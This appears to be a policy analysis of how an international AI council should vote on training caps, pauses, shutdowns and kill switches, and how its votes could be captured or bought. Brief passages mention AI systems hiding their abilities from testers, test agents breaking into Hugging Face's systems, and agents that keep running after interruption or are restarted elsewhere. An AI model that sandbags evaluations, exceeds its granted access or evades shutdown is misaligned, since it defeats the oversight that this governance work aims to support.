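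An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no government has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notification. Two sets of adjustments each took effect about eight months after the parties adopted them. One was adopted in London on 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The other was adopted in December 1995 and took effect the following August, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

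Adding a new chemical requires an amendment under Article 9 of the Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention. If the parties can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the amendment, but it binds only states that ratify it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it takes effect 90 days after two-thirds of them have ratified it.

The Vienna Convention also has an opt-out procedure for annexes on scientific, technical and administrative matters. Under Article 10, a new annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected in writing, whereas an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

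Opt-outs can leave a treaty's members with different obligations. Bélanger and Morin give the example of the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants. Its parties had added 20 substances, of which China had accepted 11, India eight and Australia none. An opt-out from a lower training cap would do more damage, because developers could move their largest training runs to the country that had opted out. A single dangerous model trained there could affect everyone. An AI council should therefore copy the Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments when it changes a numerical limit.

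It would need to act faster, though. The later consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol* requires the Secretariat to circulate proposals at least six months before the meeting that considers them. If an adjustment then took eight more months to take effect, the process would last at least 14 months. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, a fixed training cap would by then allow the equivalent of eight times as much computation. An emergency power would have to cover that interval.

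The parties to the Protocol have also changed the voting rule for adjustments. The original consumption test let a few countries that used most of the chemicals block an adjustment. The London Amendment, also on the Ozone Secretariat's website, replaced this test with two separate majorities, one among developing countries that qualify for special terms and one among all other parties. An adjustment still needs a two-thirds majority overall.

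The two groups now work like the chambers at the International Seabed Authority. An AI treaty with a test like the original one, but based on computing power instead of chemicals, would probably let the United States alone block any change. Requiring separate majorities would prevent this, but the United States would then need allies to stop a cut that mainly affected its own companies.

### Which voting rules survive a vote on themselves

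A special threshold offers little protection if members can change it with fewer votes. Suppose raising a cap takes ten votes, but changing the voting rules takes eight. Eight members can first reduce the threshold to eight and then raise the cap.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) describes a similar case in California. School bonds needed the support of two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%, so the change passed with less support than a school bond would need under the new rule.

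Members could also weaken a threshold by changing what it measures. Miotti counts single-precision (32-bit) operations. Scher and colleagues count operations in the developer's own format or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A council that changed its counting method could let developers train larger models without raising the cap. Any special rule for loosening a limit should therefore also cover changes to definitions and exemptions.

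Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if members using it would not vote to replace it. If a decision takes s votes, the rule is self-stable when fewer than s members prefer any given alternative rule. In their model, members don't yet know how they will vote on future proposals, only how likely each of them is to want a change from the status quo.

If all members are equally likely to want change, simple majority rule is self-stable, and with an odd number of members it is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if everyone is very cautious, because each member still expects to be in the majority more often than in the minority. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) summarises the result without the condition that members are equally likely to want change, but when they are not, there may be no self-stable rule.

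In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five members each have a 50% chance of wanting change, the fourth has a 37.5% chance and the fifth has about a 19% chance. The first three would prefer that a change require two votes, the fourth would prefer three and the fifth would prefer four. The members use the current voting rule to decide whether to replace it.

| Votes needed now | Members who want to change the rule | What happens |
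|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | They raise the threshold |
| 2 | The two most cautious | They have the two votes needed to raise it to 3 |
| 3 | The other three | They have the three votes needed to lower it to 2 |
| 4 | All except the most cautious | They have the four votes needed to lower it to 3 |
| 5 | All five | They lower the threshold |

The members would keep switching between two votes and three. A treaty could prevent this by banning thresholds below a simple majority, which is three votes here. Barbera and Jackson prove that at least one of the remaining rules is always self-stable.

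A separate, higher threshold for changing the rules also helps, but two-thirds may not be enough. Suppose a council of 16 decides by simple majority, or nine votes, and eleven members almost never want to lower the cap while five almost always do. Under Barbera and Jackson's model, the eleven would prefer decisions to require 11 votes. If changing the rules takes two-thirds, they have just enough votes to make that change. Lowering the cap would then become harder because most members were already against it.

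A council that makes ordinary decisions by simple majority and changes its voting rules only by unanimity is always self-stable, however much its members differ. There is always at least one member who doesn't want a higher threshold for ordinary decisions and at least one who doesn't want a lower one, and any member can veto a change to the rules.

MIRI's September draft comes close to this combination. The council changes limits by simple majority, and any party can block a change to the voting procedures. In the model, the same members vote on both, whereas in the draft the council votes on limits and all parties vote on amendments. The voting procedures should still be protected as long as at least one party prefers the existing rule.

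A self-stable rule may still be a bad one, because the theory predicts which rules members will keep, not which will limit AI safely. Barbera and Jackson also acknowledge that their model is highly simplified. It assumes that members have equal votes, form opinions independently and never join or leave. An AI council might have two rival blocs, and its members might care far more about avoiding one particular decision than about winning most votes.

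The model is of little use for analyzing the November council while it has only two members, because a simple majority and unanimity both require two votes. The two rules would differ once a third country joined. If the council kept its consensus rule, the new member would gain a veto that the others could remove only with its consent. The United States and China would therefore have good reason to agree on the voting rule for a larger council before admitting anyone.

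They could also provide for a gradual move away from consensus. Barbera and Jackson quote a draft constitution for the European Union under which national leaders could agree unanimously to let ministers decide by qualified majority in an area that had required unanimity. With a similar clause, Washington and Beijing could begin with a veto over every change to the cap. If they came to trust the inspections, they could then let a majority of an enlarged council lower the cap while keeping their vetoes over raising it.

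## Ordering a pause or a permanent shutdown

Members can usually debate a training cap for weeks, but they may have only hours to decide whether to stop a system.

If the council shuts down a safe system by mistake, a permanent shutdown does more harm than a pause, because people lose the system for good instead of only until the developer restarts it. Permanent shutdown therefore calls for stronger evidence, and probably for more votes.

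### How likely a disaster has to be

As with raising a cap, the council has to weigh two possible errors, stopping a safe system and leaving a dangerous one running. Let C be the loss from the first error, L the loss from the second, and p the probability that the system will cause a disaster if it keeps running. Stopping the system has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, because the stop is wasted only if the system was safe. Leaving it running has an expected loss of pL. Stopping is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is 99 times C, the council should stop any system with more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

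Suppose a disaster would cost $990 billion, a needless pause $10 billion and a needless decommissioning $110 billion. Compared with doing nothing, a pause is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1%, and decommissioning is worthwhile if it is above 10%.

A council that can pause a system should compare decommissioning with a pause. Suppose a pause would prevent nine-tenths of the damage, and the remaining tenth would come from someone stealing the parameters or secretly restarting the system. Compared with a pause, decommissioning would save another $99 billion if the system was dangerous and waste another $100 billion if it was safe. It would make sense only if the chance of disaster was at least slightly above 50%.

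A pause also gives inspectors time to test the system, so the council may know much more when it decides whether to make the stop permanent. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would protect this option by making developers keep a stopped model's parameters and operating records. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that no other American proposal would require this.

The formula is less helpful when L is human extinction. If members treat that loss as unlimited, the threshold falls to zero, so they would have to stop every system that anyone could imagine going wrong. They would still need to agree on what counts as credible evidence.

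### How many votes a stop should take

The 1% threshold is a probability and doesn't determine how many votes the council should require. Suppose each of 15 members recognises a real danger with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm about a safe system with probability 0.2. Members judge independently and vote according to their judgment. In the last column, 1% of the systems they consider are assumed to be dangerous, each needless stop counts as 1, and each missed danger counts as 99.

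| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped | Cost of errors per 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 0.01% | 2,760 |
| 8 | 95% | 0.4% | 540 |
| 7 | 98% | 2% | 330 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 6% | 640 |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 96% | 9,550 |

A two-thirds rule almost never stops a safe system, but it fails to stop more than a quarter of the dangerous ones. Requiring seven votes, one short of a majority, minimizes the total harm from these two kinds of error.

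If exactly seven members see a danger, the probability that the system is dangerous rises from 1% to about 2.5%, which is enough to justify a pause. If only six do, it falls to about 0.3%. If ten do, it rises to about 95%, so a council that waits for ten votes requires far more certainty than the stopping rule does.

In the earlier example, decommissioning is justified only if the probability that the system is dangerous is at least about 50%. Eight votes imply a probability of only 19%, but nine imply 69%. On these figures, the council should require seven votes for a pause and nine for a permanent shutdown. A pause should require eight votes if only one system in 1,000 were dangerous, and six if one in ten were.

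Such calculations are based on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong, a larger group is less likely to reach the right answer.

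With the probabilities used here, a very large council would almost always be right if it required any share of votes between 20% and 70%. A two-thirds rule is only just inside that range. Tripling the council to 45 members would raise the share of dangers that a simple majority catches from 95% to 99.7%, but the share that a two-thirds majority catches only from 72% to about 75%.

AI systems that hide their abilities from testers could push each member's chance of recognising a danger below 50%, the dividing line in Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a 15-member council recognised only 40% of dangers, a rule requiring eight votes would catch 21% of them, and a rule requiring six would catch 60%. Adding members would make a simple majority even less likely to act.

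### When members rely on the same information

Fifteen governments probably wouldn't have 15 independent sources of evidence. Most would depend on the council's inspectors or an ally's intelligence. Suppose there are only five sources, each as reliable as a member was before, with three members relying on each.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
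| 10 | 53% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 84% | 6% |
| 6 | 97% | 26% |

Both kinds of error become more common under all three rules. If all 15 members followed a single report, the threshold would make no difference. The council would stop 70% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, just as the report's author would alone.

Sharing evidence can also help, because one member may have something decisive, such as a document from a whistleblower. But members who speak late may follow those who spoke first, especially if the first speaker is the United States or China. Members could submit written assessments before they see anyone else's, then discuss the evidence and vote.

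### Voting strategically

Even members who care only about safety may have a reason to ignore their own experts when voting. Under the ten-vote rule, a member's vote changes the result only if exactly nine of the other 14 members vote to stop. In that case, if the others had voted honestly, the probability of danger would be about 69% even if the member's own experts had found nothing. A member that wanted to stop any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous should therefore vote to stop it whatever its experts thought. If every member reasoned this way, the votes would provide no information about the system.

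Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that the same reasoning affects juries. A jury that must be unanimous to convict can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority, because each juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict.

The seven-vote rule avoids this problem in the example. A member's vote decides the outcome when exactly six others vote to stop. The probability of danger is then 2.5% if the member's experts see a danger and 0.3% if they don't, so the member does best by voting honestly. A threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error would be therefore makes honest voting easier, as long as members agree on those harms.

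Governments would also have commercial and military reasons for their votes. If three of the 15 members always voted to protect a developer, the council would catch 96% of dangers with a six-vote threshold, 72% with eight and 25% with ten. If three always voted to stop a rival's systems, it would stop a safe system 44% of the time with a six-vote threshold, 7% with eight and 0.4% with ten. A low threshold therefore works well when members shield their own companies, but makes it much easier for them to harass rival companies.

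### When one member can act alone

If any one of the 15 members could stop a system, a safe system would have only a 4% chance of staying on. The Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value is likely to take it, so the risk of a mistake grows with the number of people who can act.

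The unilateralist's curse also applies to building AI. Suppose 15 developers could each train a dangerous system, and each had an independent 30% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one went ahead would be 99.5%. This is a good reason to require a collective decision before developers take such risks, but it is an equally good reason not to let any one government stop them.

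One remedy is for each member to ask how likely the danger would be if no other member had raised the alarm. In the example, if one member saw a danger and the other 14 honestly reported none, the probability of danger would be about one in 26 million. A government whose spies had found evidence the others lacked would have good reason to reject that figure, but it could share the evidence before acting.

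MIRI's November 2025 draft gives individual countries more freedom than this. Under its article on "protective actions", any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and if it is, the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would defend themselves anyway, and that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse.

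If 20 countries were capable of such an attack and each had a 5% chance of misreading the evidence, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 64%. The Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards. Since its decisions require consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own action was wrong.

Unilateral power is better suited to a short pause. A council could let any member stop a system for 48 hours, after which it would restart unless seven members voted to extend the pause. The rules would need to limit repeated requests, for example by suspending a member's power for a year after the council had declined to extend two of its pauses.

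### Reversing the default

A council can also make a system's permission expire unless members renew it. If renewal takes ten of 15 votes, any six members can stop the system by refusing to support renewal. The council then stops 99.6% of dangerous systems and 6% of safe ones, as it would if six votes were enough to order a stop. Under a two-thirds requirement, stopping a system is therefore easier when members must vote to continue it than when they must vote to stop it.

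With a simple majority of all 15 members, either side needs eight votes, so the default matters only when some members are absent or abstain. Absences and abstentions help keep the system running if the council must vote to stop it, and help shut it down if the council must vote to renew its permission to run.

Frequent renewal increases the number of false alarms. If members reassessed a safe system every month and their errors were independent each time, the six-vote rule would have a 53% chance of stopping it at least once in a year. The council could reduce that chance by renewing permission less often and keeping a separate power to order an emergency pause.

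Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead by default. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 of the 41 members, and neither the requesting country nor the one facing inspection may take part in the decision.

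This makes it very hard for a suspect to block an inspection through its allies. But no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule's effect is difficult to judge. The threat of an inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have avoided requesting inspections because a confrontation could lead to inspections of their own sites.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the challenge inspections in their November agreement on the chemical weapons procedure, but they reversed the default by requiring both the United States and China to approve an inspection. Either can therefore prevent one on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, although it has to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. MIRI's September draft required a majority of its 15-member council, so no suspected country could block an inspection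 alone. Since the November agreement depends on catching secret projects, the chemical weapons rule would have suited it better.

The WTO reverses the default more completely in trade disputes. Before 1995, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. The WTO's "reverse consensus" rule made adoption almost automatic, because members adopt a ruling unless everyone present, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

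However, a reversed default works only if the institutions it relies on can keep operating. WTO members still needed ordinary consensus to appoint judges to the Appellate Body, and the United States blocked new appointments. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear a case. Losing countries could then stop a decision from taking effect by appealing it to a body that could not rule.

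An AI council might let its technical secretariat order a pause that stays in force unless 12 of the 15 members vote to lift it, so any four members could keep it in place. Suppose the secretariat would pause 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, and members judged independently with the same probabilities as before. Members would uphold almost all the justified pauses and 35% of the mistaken ones. Overall, about 90% of dangerous systems and 3.5% of safe ones would stay paused. The council could stop the dangerous systems that the secretariat missed only if members could also start the process themselves.

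### Approving and pausing training in MIRI's November draft

Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP begins, the November draft lets either the American or the Chinese inspectors refuse to approve it or demand changes. Once training has started, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". But either country can veto that order, so the pause lasts only if both accept it.

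The table applies the earlier probabilities to the two countries. Its second row covers only runs that the technical body has already ordered to pause.

| Stage | Who can decide alone | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Either country can refuse approval | 91% | 36% |
| During training | Either country can veto a pause | 49% | 4% |

This is backwards, because the evidence improves as training proceeds. Once a run is under way, the technical body can request and test copies of the partly trained model. But by the time it finds something alarming, the country whose company is training the model can cancel the pause.

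Drafters could fix this by making the inspectors' approval expire at set stages of a training run. Each country would then keep its power to stop training when new evidence arrived. A mistaken refusal would do fairly little harm, since the developer could resume from its last saved copy of the model.

The inspectors don't have to give reasons for refusing, and a developer can appeal only to the council, where the same two governments sit. Fear of retaliation would discourage the United States and China from blocking each other's companies without good cause. A French or Brazilian developer would have less protection, because its government has no inspectors who could refuse an American or Chinese training run in return. The technical body can reduce the problem by presuming approval for categories of training it considers safe, though either country could veto that too.

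The training article's power to pause covers training runs, not models already in use. Scher and colleagues focused on training because controlling the use of existing models would require more invasive measures. If researchers discovered that a widely used model was dangerous, the council would have to agree on a response, or a single country might resort to a protective action.

### MAGIC and the burden of proof

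Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *MULTINATIONAL AGI CONSORTIUM (MAGIC)*, propose a stricter default, under which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban everyone else from training above a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP and would require cloud-computing companies to enforce the limit.

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. They would develop more powerful models only if they succeeded. Otherwise MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or a scientific breakthrough. Staff would also need ways to abort a training run that showed signs of dangerous abilities.

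With only one permitted developer, whether a dangerous model gets built would no longer depend on the most optimistic of many companies. The council could also stop development more easily because it would control the laboratory. But one mistaken judgement at MAGIC could be enough to cause a disaster, since no other laboratory would have comparable systems to check its work. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralisation could limit innovation, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

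The MAGIC proposal doesn't specify who would decide that a model was safe or how many votes it would take. These rules could determine whether MAGIC ever built anything. Under the earlier probabilities, if 15 members had to agree unanimously that a model was safe, they would approve only 4% of safe models. If eight votes were enough, they would approve 99.6% of safe models, but also 5% of dangerous ones.

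Even if the council required proof, it would still have to weigh the two errors. Researchers can prove that a program has certain properties, but the council would have to judge whether those properties are enough to make it safe in the world.

### Who could carry out the order

One government has already shown how quickly it can stop a model used around the world. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, while Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known. The company trained a filter to block the method, and by 1 July the public model was available worldwide again.

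The order was an export-control measure, and Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that no law on AI authorised it. It worked because the company was American and obeyed. Users in other countries lost access to the models, and their governments had no say. That gives those governments a good reason to want a council, even one that depended on Washington for enforcement.

Stopping an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using other software, can require action by several companies in different countries. Perez identifies six places to interrupt an agent.

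| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | Why the activity might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Other software may carry out earlier instructions |
| The agent's access to tools | Business using the agent | The agent may find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or a cloud company | Someone may restart the program elsewhere |
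| The servers running the model | Model developer | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The chips | Chipmaker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems remain |

A council's order would have to specify which methods of stopping the system to use and in what sequence. Cutting the power, for example, might destroy the records investigators need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a shutdown plan should identify which essential services must continue and how to provide them without the system.

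The council might not know which developer to order to stop. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A council that could act only against a named developer would have acted too late.

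Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or be able to stop it. None of those in force covers servers, chips or the power supply. Governments would therefore need new laws before they could reliably enforce a council's orders.

Legal authority would solve only part of the problem. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm, and nothing had stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of these, a stop was conceivable, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technical means in 126. Among systems that acted with little supervision, however, technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. That group is small, and Perez warns that the classification of autonomy was among the least reliable. The figures still suggest that a council should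 require developers to prove they can stop an agent before letting them release it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would create some of this capacity in the United States. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so, and the order would stay in force while a company sought reconsideration. In late November, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before its session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Frazier warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it is still unclear who would trigger such switches, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified.

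Even if the bill passed, it might not let the US government carry out a council's precautionary pause. As Perez reads it, the Secretary could act only after a defined incident had occurred. A council following the 1% rule would want to stop many systems before any incident occurred. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting a system. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, expire unless the authorities show a fresh need for them, and say what a developer must do to resume.

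Once a developer has published a model's parameters, no order can reliably shut the model down, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and nobody can be sure of destroying every copy. Scher and colleagues accept this for existing open models and try only to prevent large-scale further training. Decommissioning is therefore realistic only for models whose developers have kept the parameters secure.

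### Kill switches and divided model weights

A kill switch could make the council less dependent on the government that hosts a data centre. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis judged that data-centre controls, including switches that disable the chips, faced no technological hurdles. They rated controls built into the chips as much less ready, because these lacked even working prototypes.

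Controls built into chips could make shutdown the default. A chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation, so a government could not keep a forbidden system running by ignoring an order. Perez notes that the outcome would still depend on who decided whether to renew the authorisation and on what evidence. The issuers would also need protection against hackers, who could otherwise shut down data centres or keep a dangerous system running.

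Scher and colleagues mention letting American and Chinese officials each permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters to discourage withdrawal from the agreement, but they leave this out of their draft. Giving one side this power would be dangerous because, in a crisis, each country might fear losing its chips first and feel pressure to act before the other did. A switch that disabled the chips for a few days would leave time to correct a mistake.

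In Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. The aim is to stop the United States from seizing control of the project, which would have half of its data centres on American soil. Forethought doesn't specify whether one country could use a switch alone. With the probabilities used earlier, letting any founder act alone would stop a safe system 87% of the time, while requiring all nine to agree would stop a dangerous one only 4% of the time. The plan would also have to prevent the United States from disconnecting the switches on its own territory, or they couldn't stop it from seizing control.

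Forethought's second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights (its parameters) and give each founder a part. If engineers can make this work, six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock the weights, so any four could keep a locked model from running. If the founders judged as the council members did, they would keep 97% of dangerous models locked and 9% of safe ones.

The protection would weaken as soon as the founders unlocked the weights, because whoever ran the data centre might be able to copy them. Unless the project used secure hardware that never exposed a complete copy, the founders would have to rely on the kill switches once the model was running.

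Dividing the weights could also make a permanent shutdown as easy as a pause. If rebuilding the model took any six of the nine parts and nobody had another copy, four founders could keep it locked by withholding their parts or destroy it forever by deleting them. The founders could prevent this by storing encrypted backups of every part with a neutral custodian and requiring a larger majority to destroy the backups.

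## Capture of seats and votes

A voting rule protects a council's purpose only if the members vote with that purpose in mind. A company or government with enough at stake might try to choose the members, pay or threaten them, or control the evidence and staff they rely on.

### How capture differs from influence

Capture means that one interest uses a council to serve itself against the council's purpose. In their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss add two tests for national regulators. The regulator's decisions must repeatedly favour an industry, because a single bad decision could be a mistake. The industry must also have deliberately caused this bias.

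By these tests, a developer that uses sound safety evidence to persuade a council to raise a training cap has influence, even if it earns billions from the change. If the Dutch government voted to protect ASML's sales, it would be representing an interest, as other members would expect. A developer hiding its failed tests, or a government paying other members to exempt its companies from the cap, would look much more like capture.

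Company seats do not amount to capture by themselves. Common Dreams reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency planned to hold the first meeting of an AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026, with Salesforce's chief executive as a co-chair and Amazon's as a member. Such a body gives companies access to officials, but everyone can see whose interests the executives represent.

Capture can tighten the rules as well as loosen them. An established developer might welcome a low cap on new models because it would stop competitors from catching up. People also disagree about what a council is for. A country that hopes AI will bring cheaper medicine might see a strict cap as the leading powers' way of protecting their head start. Accusations of capture are therefore hard to settle unless the treaty defines the council's goals and the evidence needed to justify changing a limit.

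### Choosing who sits

The easiest way to influence a council's votes may be to influence who gets elected to it. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win election to the Security Council. This doesn't prove that they buy their seats, since generous donors may also be more active diplomats. But a country with a large AI industry could similarly offer cheap computing power to governments that supported its preferred candidates for an AI council.

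UN regional groups often agree on exactly as many candidates as there are seats. When they do, someone who wins over a group's leading members may not need to persuade anyone else.

If any state can take a seat, a government with a stake in the outcome can recruit new members to vote with it. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) admits any country, including those without a coast. It grew from about 40 members in 2000 to nearly 90 a decade later, while supporters and opponents of whaling accused each other of recruiting states for their votes. SCSP's plan would base votes on AI companies, so a government could gain votes by hosting more of them.

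Expert bodies have a similar weakness, because someone has to nominate the experts. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia when the General Assembly appointed the panel. The panel's only Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank. He may judge the evidence fairly, but his promise to take no instructions from governments is harder to verify than a university professor's.

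### How the threshold changes what a buyer needs

Governments can win votes by offering aid or trade, or by threatening to withdraw it, so they seldom need to pay cash. In November 1990 Yemen, then an elected member of the Security Council, voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The United States soon cut about $70 million in aid to Yemen.

Raising the voting threshold makes it more expensive to buy a decision and cheaper to block one. Suppose a developer wants a council of 15 to raise the training cap, and five members already agree. The developer also wants to block an order to shut down one of its models, and 12 members support the order.

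| Votes needed | Members to win over to raise the cap | Members to turn against the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 |

Under a three-quarters rule, one member could block the model's shutdown. If the rule requires 12 votes in favour, that member could do so by abstaining or missing the meeting, which is easier to explain at home than voting no.

Counting only the votes cast makes abstentions much less useful to the developer. Under such a two-thirds rule, the developer could still defeat the order by getting just three members to switch from yes to no, but it would need seven abstentions.

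A council worried about capture by developers should require many votes to loosen limits and few to order a shutdown. But the low shutdown threshold would also make it easier for a company to get a competitor's model stopped. If permission to run a system expires unless the council votes to renew it, a developer would have to capture enough votes for renewal, and a higher threshold would make that harder.

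### Why a buyer may pay for extra votes

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that buying more votes than a motion needs can be cheaper than buying just enough when a rival is also buying. In the paper's model, one buyer makes offers to the members, the other sees those offers and makes its own, and each member votes for the side that leaves it better off.

Suppose a developer wants a 15-member council to pass a motion by simple majority, a campaign to stop it has $120 million, and the members care only about the money. If the developer paid just eight members, its opponents would need to win back only one, so it would have to offer each of the eight $120 million, or $960 million in total. If it paid ten, its opponents would have to win back three, so $40 million each would be enough, or $400 million in total. Paying all 15 would cost only $15 million each, or $225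 million in total, because the opponents would have to win back eight.

If a motion needs k votes, the developer pays m members equally and its opponents have $W to spend, then passing the motion costs the developer mW/(m − k + 1) in total. The next table shows how this cost changes with the number of votes required. It also shows what the developer would pay all 15 members to block a motion if its opponents had the same $120 million.

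| Votes needed | Passing a motion, paying only the minimum | Passing a motion, paying all 15 | Blocking a motion, paying all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $960 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| 10 | $1,200 million | $300 million | $180 million |
| 12 | $1,440 million | $450 million | $150 million |
| 15 | $1,800 million | $1,800 million | $120 million |

Going from a simple majority to three-quarters doubles the price of a decision and cuts the price of inaction by a third.

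Paying every member is cheapest here because the members have no views of their own. If each also needed $30 million to overcome its objections to the motion, the developer's cheapest option under a simple majority would be to pay 12 members $54 million each, which is still four more members than it needs.

The original model assumes a very large group of voters. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, adapted it to a limited number of voters, which suits a council better, and found a mistake in one of the original conditions. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired the condition by adding an assumption. The finding that buying extra votes can save money still holds.

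A buyer without a rival may also need extra votes. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2023) models a buyer who doesn't know how strongly each member objects to a proposal. If the members vote simultaneously, the cheapest way to be certain of winning is to pay at least 50% more members than the threshold requires. On a council of 15, that means at least 12 members under a simple majority and all 15 under a two-thirds rule.

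Each bribe can be small. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who went to prison for jury tampering. Hoffa apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. A juror who believes this has little reason to refuse a small bribe, since refusing wouldn't change the verdict. The same reasoning applies to committees of experts.

Investigators should therefore look for small favours to many members, including some whose votes made no difference. A secret ballot would also help, because a buyer could not check whether a member had voted as agreed. But it would hide governments' votes from their own citizens, which is a serious drawback for a council that decides how much danger everyone should accept.

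### Aid to members of the Security Council

The best evidence that powerful states pay for votes comes from the ten elected seats on the UN Security Council. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid countries received while they held a seat with what they received at other times. American aid rose by 59% when a country joined the Council, and UN aid rose by 8%. For a typical developing country, the increase was about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN.

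The increase in aid began around a country's election to the Council and disappeared when it left. It was larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote was worth more. In those years a member could expect about $45 million extra from the United States. If donors had only been rewarding well-run countries, the aid would probably not have followed Council terms so closely.

The rise in UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, where the United States has long had great influence. A government that doesn't want to be seen paying for a vote may be able to have an international organisation pay instead.

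Later research found the same pattern at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2009, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland published a study of 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. They found that elected members of the Security Council were more likely to receive IMF loans, and some evidence that those loans carried fewer conditions.

The money may not help the people of the countries that receive it. In 2010, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found that the economies of elected Security Council members shrank over their two-year term and the two years after it by 3.5% relative to those of similar countries that had not won a seat. The effect was strongest in non-democracies, where leaders could more easily use the aid to stay in power.

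These studies measure payments to members, not changes in their votes, and some of the countries would have voted with the United States anyway. Even so, donors clearly thought the seats were worth paying for. An AI council with rotating members can expect offers of aid or chips to its members to rise just before it votes on a major limit.

### Votes on whaling

The IWC is a closer match for an AI council, because it sets limits on an industry that a few members want to protect. It voted to ban commercial whaling in 1982, and changing the ban takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Andrew Miller and Nives Dolšak in 2007, and Jonathan Strand and John Tuman in 2012, found statistical links between Japanese aid and members' support for Japan's position. Japan has denied buying votes. Part of the link could reflect shared interests, since many recipients are island states that depend on fishing.

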